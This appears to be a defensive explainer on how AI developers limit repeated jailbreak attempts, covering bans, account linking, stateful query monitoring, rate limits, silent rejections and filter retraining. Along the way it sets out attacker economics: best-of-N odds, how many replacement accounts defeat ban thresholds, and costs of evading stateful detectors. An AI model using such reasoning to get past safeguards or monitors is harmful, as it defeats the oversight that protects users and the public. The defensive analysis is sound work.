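According to OpenAI's guide, a business that builds products on its models and repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue beyond a stated period, usually seven days, OpenAI ends the business's access to GPT-5. The delay gives an honest business time to find the cause, but an attacker with their own developer account can use it to keep trying for up to a week.

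Counting flags across a whole organisation can get a legitimate app banned. If an app has 1,000 users who each send 20 messages a day, a 0.1% false-flag rate would produce about 20 false flags a day, so a ban after five flags would shut the app down within hours. OpenAI therefore recommends that apps attach a scrambled identifier for each user to that user's requests, so that OpenAI can block one user instead of the whole organisation. This helps only if the app stops the blocked user from opening another account. It is also hard on anyone blocked by mistake, because OpenAI can't currently unblock an individual identifier.

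Anthropic bans accounts for repeated violations of its usage policy, among other reasons, according to its help page on appeals. For businesses that use its API, it bases warnings on the level of violations across the entire account. It may also put an organisation on hold for unusual activity, which cuts off members whose own accounts are in good standing until someone asks for a review.

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, almost eight times the 1.45 million that Anthropic reported for the previous half-year. Users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and the company overturned 42,000 bans, which is about 11% of appeals and 0.4% of bans.

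Neither percentage measures how often a ban is wrong, because many harmless users may never appeal and people running thousands of fake accounts have little reason to. The totals also cover every kind of ban, including those for opening an account from an unsupported country, so they don't show how well counting filter flags works. They do indicate the workload, since 398,000 appeals would keep about 66 people busy for six months if each took ten minutes. Anthropic warned users on its help page that replies were taking longer than normal after a recent launch.

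### Linking one account to another

A ban does little to stop an attacker who can replace the account. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude as training data for their own models. The companies went through resellers that replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the data collection with other customers' requests.

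These campaigns weren't attempts to beat a safety filter, and most attackers don't have an AI company's budget. But they show that an attacker could have far more than 200 accounts. With 24,000 accounts and a ban at the fifth flag, an attacker could make 120,000 attempts. Even if each attempt had only a one in 100,000 chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 70%.

Anthropic traced the campaigns through internet addresses, shared payment methods, synchronised timing and other details of the requests. It has since built tools to detect coordinated activity across many accounts. It also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes people most often used to set up fraudulent accounts.

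Linking an attacker's accounts to each other can help the developer even if it rarely works. Suppose the investigation after each ban has a 1% chance of uncovering all the attacker's other accounts, and the developer then shuts them down together. An attacker with p = 0.1% and an unlimited supply of accounts would otherwise succeed eventually, but now has only about a 33% chance of succeeding before the shutdown. If the chance of discovery is 10% per ban, the attacker's chance falls to about 5%. The attacker can start again afterwards, but needs new payment methods and connections as well as new accounts.

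Wrongly linking users can do more damage than wrongly flagging a request. Students at one university may share an internet address and an interest in toxicology, and a program that treats them as one attacker could ban a whole department.

### Detecting related requests

Developers can also identify attacking accounts by the content of their requests, because variants of one request keep its meaning. A developer that stores past exchanges can look for the same request in different forms. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* that guided search had passed two deployed classifiers, one after about 660,000 queries costing $330 and the other after about 800,000 queries costing $210. The accounts it used were exempt from bans. The institute recommended monitoring across queries.

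The idea goes back at least to Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, who worked on image classifiers. An attacker who wants a classifier to mislabel a picture typically submits thousands of slightly different versions. Chen and colleagues argued that a defender should look for this pattern instead of judging each picture separately. Their detector works as follows:

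1. A neural network turns each picture into a list of 256 numbers, so that pictures that look alike get similar lists.
2. The service stores these lists for each user, for a limited time or up to a limited number.
3. It compares every new picture with the 50 most similar ones in that user's history.
4. If the average distance is below a threshold, the service reports an attack and can ban the account.

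The researchers set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary pictures would trigger the detector. They then counted the detections each attack triggered, since an attacker would lose an account for each one. Two standard attacks still succeeded every time, but they triggered an average of 288 and 6,377 detections, respectively. The researchers also tried to evade their own detector. Their most effective attack succeeded 76% of the time and triggered an average of 97 detections.

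Chen and colleagues also estimated how much time or money that attacker would need to avoid detection entirely on a single account. If the service remembered pictures for 100 hours, the attack would take more than a year. If it remembered the last 10,000 pictures, the attacker would need about 970,000 queries, which would cost around $1,500 at the price of a Google image service, compared with $20 against a service without the detector. Remembering 10,000 pictures would cost the defender less than a tenth of a cent per user per month in storage.

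The $1,500 is less impressive given how little accounts cost. At the Cambridge index's average US price, 97 replacement accounts would cost about $25, so an attacker would presumably accept the bans and keep buying. The detector works only if accounts are expensive or it can compare histories across accounts.

*Blacklight* (2020) points out that the original detector had run only on small pictures, and that it cleared its memory after each detection because comparing queries took a lot of computation. In a comparison with Blacklight, the original detector caught only a small proportion of the queries in an attack, which left it vulnerable to a persistent attacker with several accounts. *AdvQDet* (2024) also compares each new query with stored ones. Attackers and detectors have since adapted to each other, so a detector that works against one generation of attacks may not work against the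 next.

All these experiments used images, and harmless text would probably cause more false alarms. Chen and colleagues measured their 0.1% false-alarm rate on pictures in random order, whereas real users often send many similar things in a row. A programmer fixing a bug may submit almost the same file 50 times in an afternoon. A chat service could avoid many of these false alarms by comparing only exchanges that its filter has already flagged, since harmless users have few of those. It could then also act after fewer attempts, which would lower the attacker's chance of success. At p = 0.1%, that chance is 4.9% within 50 attempts and 0.5% within five.

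Developers now describe monitoring of this general kind for language models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) mentions automated systems that look across conversations for unsafe patterns that can't be seen in any single moment. For GPT-6 Astra, its next flagship model, OpenAI improved how its safeguards use context from several conversations, and it also searches for abuse after it has happened. Developers don't seem to have published miss rates or false-positive rates for these systems, so outsiders can't tell how many attempts an attacker could make before triggering one.

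### Rate limits

A rate limit caps how many requests an account can send in a given time. It doesn't change p or the price of an attempt, so it mainly delays the attacker. At 100 requests a day, 1,000 attempts take ten days on one account or one day on ten accounts.

Query limits high enough for business customers delay an attacker very little. The Google image service that Chen and colleagues used as an example allowed 1,800 queries a minute, enough for 1,000 attempts in 33 seconds. A limit of 100 a day would delay an attacker longer, but it would also block many legitimate programs that query a model automatically.

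A limit on flagged requests is better targeted. Suppose each flag locks the account for an hour. An attacker with one account and p = 0.1% needs about six weeks on average to get a request through. An ordinary user who sends 20 messages a day loses an hour every 50 days, while the biology researcher loses an hour every day. With 200 accounts, the attacker needs only about five hours, so the effectiveness of even this limit depends on the price of accounts.

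Delaying an attack helps only if the developer uses the time, because an attack that nobody is watching will only finish later. A ten-day delay gives investigators a chance to notice the attack, or engineers a chance to retrain the filter.

### Vague and delayed rejections

When a service clearly rejects a request, the attacker learns for free that the attempt failed. If the service instead passed blocked requests to a weaker model without saying so, the attacker would have to check every answer. In the earlier example, the filter blocked 95% of 1,000 attempts, and the attacker paid a person $1 to read each of the 50 remaining answers. With silent replacement, the attacker would pay $1,000 instead of $50. An automatic grader would cut that to $10, but it would also have many more chances to make a mistake.

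Harmless users would also find it hard to tell whether the better model had answered them. The clearest example is the silent safeguards that Anthropic briefly used on Fable 5. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users when their…*, reports that users learned of them from a 319-page safety document. After complaints, Anthropic made the safeguards visible and promised developers using the API a reason for each refusal. The episode is evidence only of how users reacted, since nobody measured whether the secrecy had hindered attackers.

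Delaying a ban after a detection also hides information, because the attacker can't tell which query triggered it. Chen and colleagues suggested this, and calculated that one version would reduce the number of accounts their best attacker needed only slightly, from 97 to 88, because each account would last a little longer.

Best-of-N attackers don't learn from rejections, so a delayed ban only gives them extra attempts. If the developer banned accounts at a random point between the fifth and tenth flag, the attacker with p = 0.1% would need about 134 accounts instead of 200. The developer has to decide whether to worry more about these attackers or about those who do learn from rejections.

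Delaying the answer has a clearer benefit, because an output filter can otherwise flag text after the user has seen it. OpenAI's guide describes withholding answers from users who may be breaking its rules until additional checks finish. If an answer fails the checks, the user sees none of it. Only these suspected users wait longer for each answer.

### Retraining after a hit

A developer who discovers a successful attack can retrain the filter to block similar ones. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how much a filter could learn from one successful example of each of six known attack strategies. A language model wrote 1,000 imitations per strategy, applied to many different harmful requests, and the researchers retrained the filter on these imitations and harmless conversations.

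On average across three models, the retrained filter cut the success rate of new attacks using the same strategies by a factor of more than 240, and that of attacks using altered versions it hadn't seen by a factor of more than 15. Training on the observed examples alone left an average success rate of about 12% over both groups of attacks, and adding the full set of imitations reduced it to 1.3%.

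Peng and colleagues adjusted the threshold to keep the refusal rate close to its original level, and refusals of harmless users on WildChat rose only slightly. False positives could rise more for users whose conversations look different, because the harmless training conversations also came from WildChat.

The success rates are averages over requests and strategies, so they don't estimate p for any one request. None of the six strategies was a plain best-of-N attack, although one of the altered versions added random characters and misspellings. The models and the filter date from 2023 and 2024. Peng and colleagues also warn that attackers who know how the retraining works might design attacks to get around it.

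Their method also assumes that the developer can recognise a successful attack afterwards. A successful attack passes the filter without being flagged, so the best clue is probably the flagged attempts around it. An account with 40 rejected variants of one request and one that was answered deserves a closer look, and the answered one is the example the developer needs for retraining. Banning the account without reviewing it would waste that example.

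OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 describes a similar routine for reported jailbreaks, in which the company reproduces each one, adds a countermeasure and tests again. OpenAI also used more than 700,000 GPU-hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which it planned to continue after launch. Its new cybersecurity safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards can hinder harmless users, and lets people retry blocked prompts on a less capable model.

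Retraining can't take back an answer that the attacker already has. In the earlier three-step task with p = 1% at each step, an attacker needed 300 attempts on average. If the developer notices the first hit immediately and retraining cuts p by a factor of 15 for the remaining steps, the average rises to about 3,100. An attacker who needs only the first answer still needs 100 attempts on average. Peng and colleagues make the same distinction, and caution that rapid retraining alone may be inadequate where a single answer can directly cause substantial harm.
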